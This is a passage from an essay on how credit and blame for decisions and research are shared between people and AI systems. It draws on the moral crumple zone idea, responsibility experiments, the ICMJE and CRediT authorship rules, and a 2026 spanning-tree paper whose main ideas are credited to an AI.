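One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who seldom flew by hand at that height, then stalled the plane. In much of the public discussion, people blamed the pilots, although automation had left them short of practice and then returned the controls to them just when the speed readings had failed.

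An agency can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to, for example by giving an officer two minutes to approve each draft when a file takes 20 minutes to read. The officer has no real control over any feature of the decision, but when a refusal is wrong, the tenant and the newspapers see the officer's signature. Unlike the stamper, this officer had no time to read the file, so the officer is blamed without being at fault or being the author of the decision.

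Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, found a related bias in the laboratory. In each pair of participants, an "actor" made decisions with help from an automated system while an "observer" watched. Each pair worked with two systems that differed in ability. Actors and observers gave similar assessments of the human's and the system's abilities and of their relative contributions. But actors tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limitations, and observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when they judged the actor's part.

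Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore hold people responsible for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust the system, as the operators at the Israeli dairy were. If an agency asked supervisors how far the decisions in its officers' letters were the officers' own rather than the AI's, the supervisors would probably overstate the officers' part, at least after something had gone wrong. Asking the officers instead would not solve the problem, since they have the opposite bias.

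### How far ratings can settle the question

People can give someone more or less credit or blame even when that person's contribution stays the same. Wu and Gerstenberg's participants held people less responsible when someone else could easily have replaced them. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that people who saw AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently. The researchers could change how humanlike the AI seemed by describing it as a tool or as an agent. Whether an official who stamps a refusal seems to be its author might therefore depend on whether the agency calls its software an "assistant" or a "decision engine".

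Labels can also affect the people who do the work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed identical public health campaigns to representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands. Attributing the campaigns to AI instead of a human changed how meaningful participants found their task and how much effort they were willing to make. How much an officer contributes to the same draft could therefore depend partly on whether the officer believes a person or an AI wrote it.

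Attitudes may have changed since the postcard and blog post experiments of 2022 and 2023. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a major result in complexity theory that Yupan Liu had proved with AI help. Aaronson writes that the use of AI would have seemed "strange and wonderful" in 2025 but was too ordinary to attract comment by November 2026. If people come to regard AI help as they regard a spell-checker, Robin could lose less credit for the same contribution.

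Most of this evidence concerns texts rather than decisions. A better experiment for the benefits office would vary the officer's work and the system's work separately. Some participants could read about a checker who settles all five features of the tenant's grant before opening the system's draft. The draft would cover two of the features in one version of the story and all five in another. If participants rated the checker lower when the draft covered more, they would be dividing a fixed total between the checker and the system. Other participants could read about officers who settle one, two, three, four or five features, and answer both "Was this the officer's decision?" and "How much of it was the officer's?" The experiment would need both questions because any concept looks like a threshold when people can only answer yes or no, and looks graded when they answer on a sliding scale.

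Even a perfect experiment would show only how people use the idea of authorship. If authorship is a status that a community grants, like a professional title, then settled agreement about who has it would largely determine who does. But if authorship is a relation between a decision and somebody's judgment, most people can be wrong about it, just as they can be wrong about whether an officer read the file. The survey would still be useful to the agency, which ought to know what tenants think a signature means.

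### A minimum and a list in research

Academic journals have had to make rules for authorship, and they use both a minimum and an itemized record. The minimum comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). To be an author under its rules, a person must meet all four of these conditions:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting its data
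2. draft the work or revise it critically
3. approve the final version
4. take responsibility for all aspects of the work

Doing more on one condition doesn't make up for missing another, so a scientist who had the central idea but never worked on the text doesn't qualify as an author. The first two conditions concern what a person did to produce the paper, while approval and responsibility are commitments that anyone could make in a minute. Journals have good reason to require both kinds of condition, because readers need somebody who knows the work and will answer for it. The need to answer for the work becomes more prominent when AI generates text. The *ESR Journals editors' joint statement on Guidelines*, from a group of radiology journals, makes authors fully responsible for such text, including its accuracy and any plagiarism in it.

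The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) is a list of 14 roles, such as conceptualization, formal analysis, validation and writing the original draft, that papers use to show who did what. It sets no minimum contribution and doesn't add the roles up. It is much like a list of a decision's features with a name beside each.

CRediT's categories are too coarse for some work done with AI. In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani propose adding nine roles. Across 45 recorded sessions of joint research, their version captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 for CRediT. Even with a finer list, people would still have to decide which roles are enough. Ye makes the same point about tracing contributions in general, arguing that a trace can't determine whether AI help should reduce somebody's professional credit, because that depends on the norms of the field.

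### The spanning-tree paper

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades.

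Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the authors on how they got their result. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the result and worked to simplify and clarify it. Like the people with the postcards, they put their names on work whose main content they attribute to an AI system, but they do so openly.

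The ICMJE's rules don't govern computer science, but they can be applied to this case as a test. Khanna, Putterman and Song clearly revised the work critically, and by posting it under their names they approved it and accepted responsibility for it. They may not have met the first condition, because setting a model to work on a well-known problem contributes little to conception, and checking a proof counts as analysis only on a generous reading of a rule written for medical data. On a strict reading, none of the three would qualify as an author. Since the ICMJE doesn't accept AI systems as authors either, a correct solution to a famous problem would then have no author, and nobody could publish it under those rules.

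An itemized record works better. The table compares the authors' account with the disclosure in *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), another paper on spanning trees from the same month, whose authors used AI in almost the opposite way.

| Task | Spanning-tree algorithm | *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* |
|---|---|---|
| Main ideas | AI | not among the tasks listed for AI |
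| Checking the results | the authors | AI used |
| Revising the text | the authors | AI used |

Either paper could fairly be called "half AI", so a single percentage could easily hide this difference. The table shows that a reader who admires the key idea should credit the model for one paper and probably the authors for the other. It doesn't show whether Khanna, Putterman and Song did enough to be authors.

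Whether the authors deserve credit depends on what the credit is for. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever made it first, and the authors say that was not them. Understanding an algorithm that already exists doesn't count as discovering it. But publishing a proof also involves deciding that the argument is correct and fit for others to rely on. The authors made that decision by working through the proof themselves, as an officer might open a draft decision, study the file and come to agree. This decision can be entirely theirs even though the main ideas are not.

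That kind of work has become more valuable as AI systems produce more proofs. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when OpenAI released 372 major mathematical results in October 2026, humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. A computer had checked some of them, so a mathematician could rely on those without following the steps. That mathematician would be in much the same position as the stamper, but with a far better reason to trust the proof.
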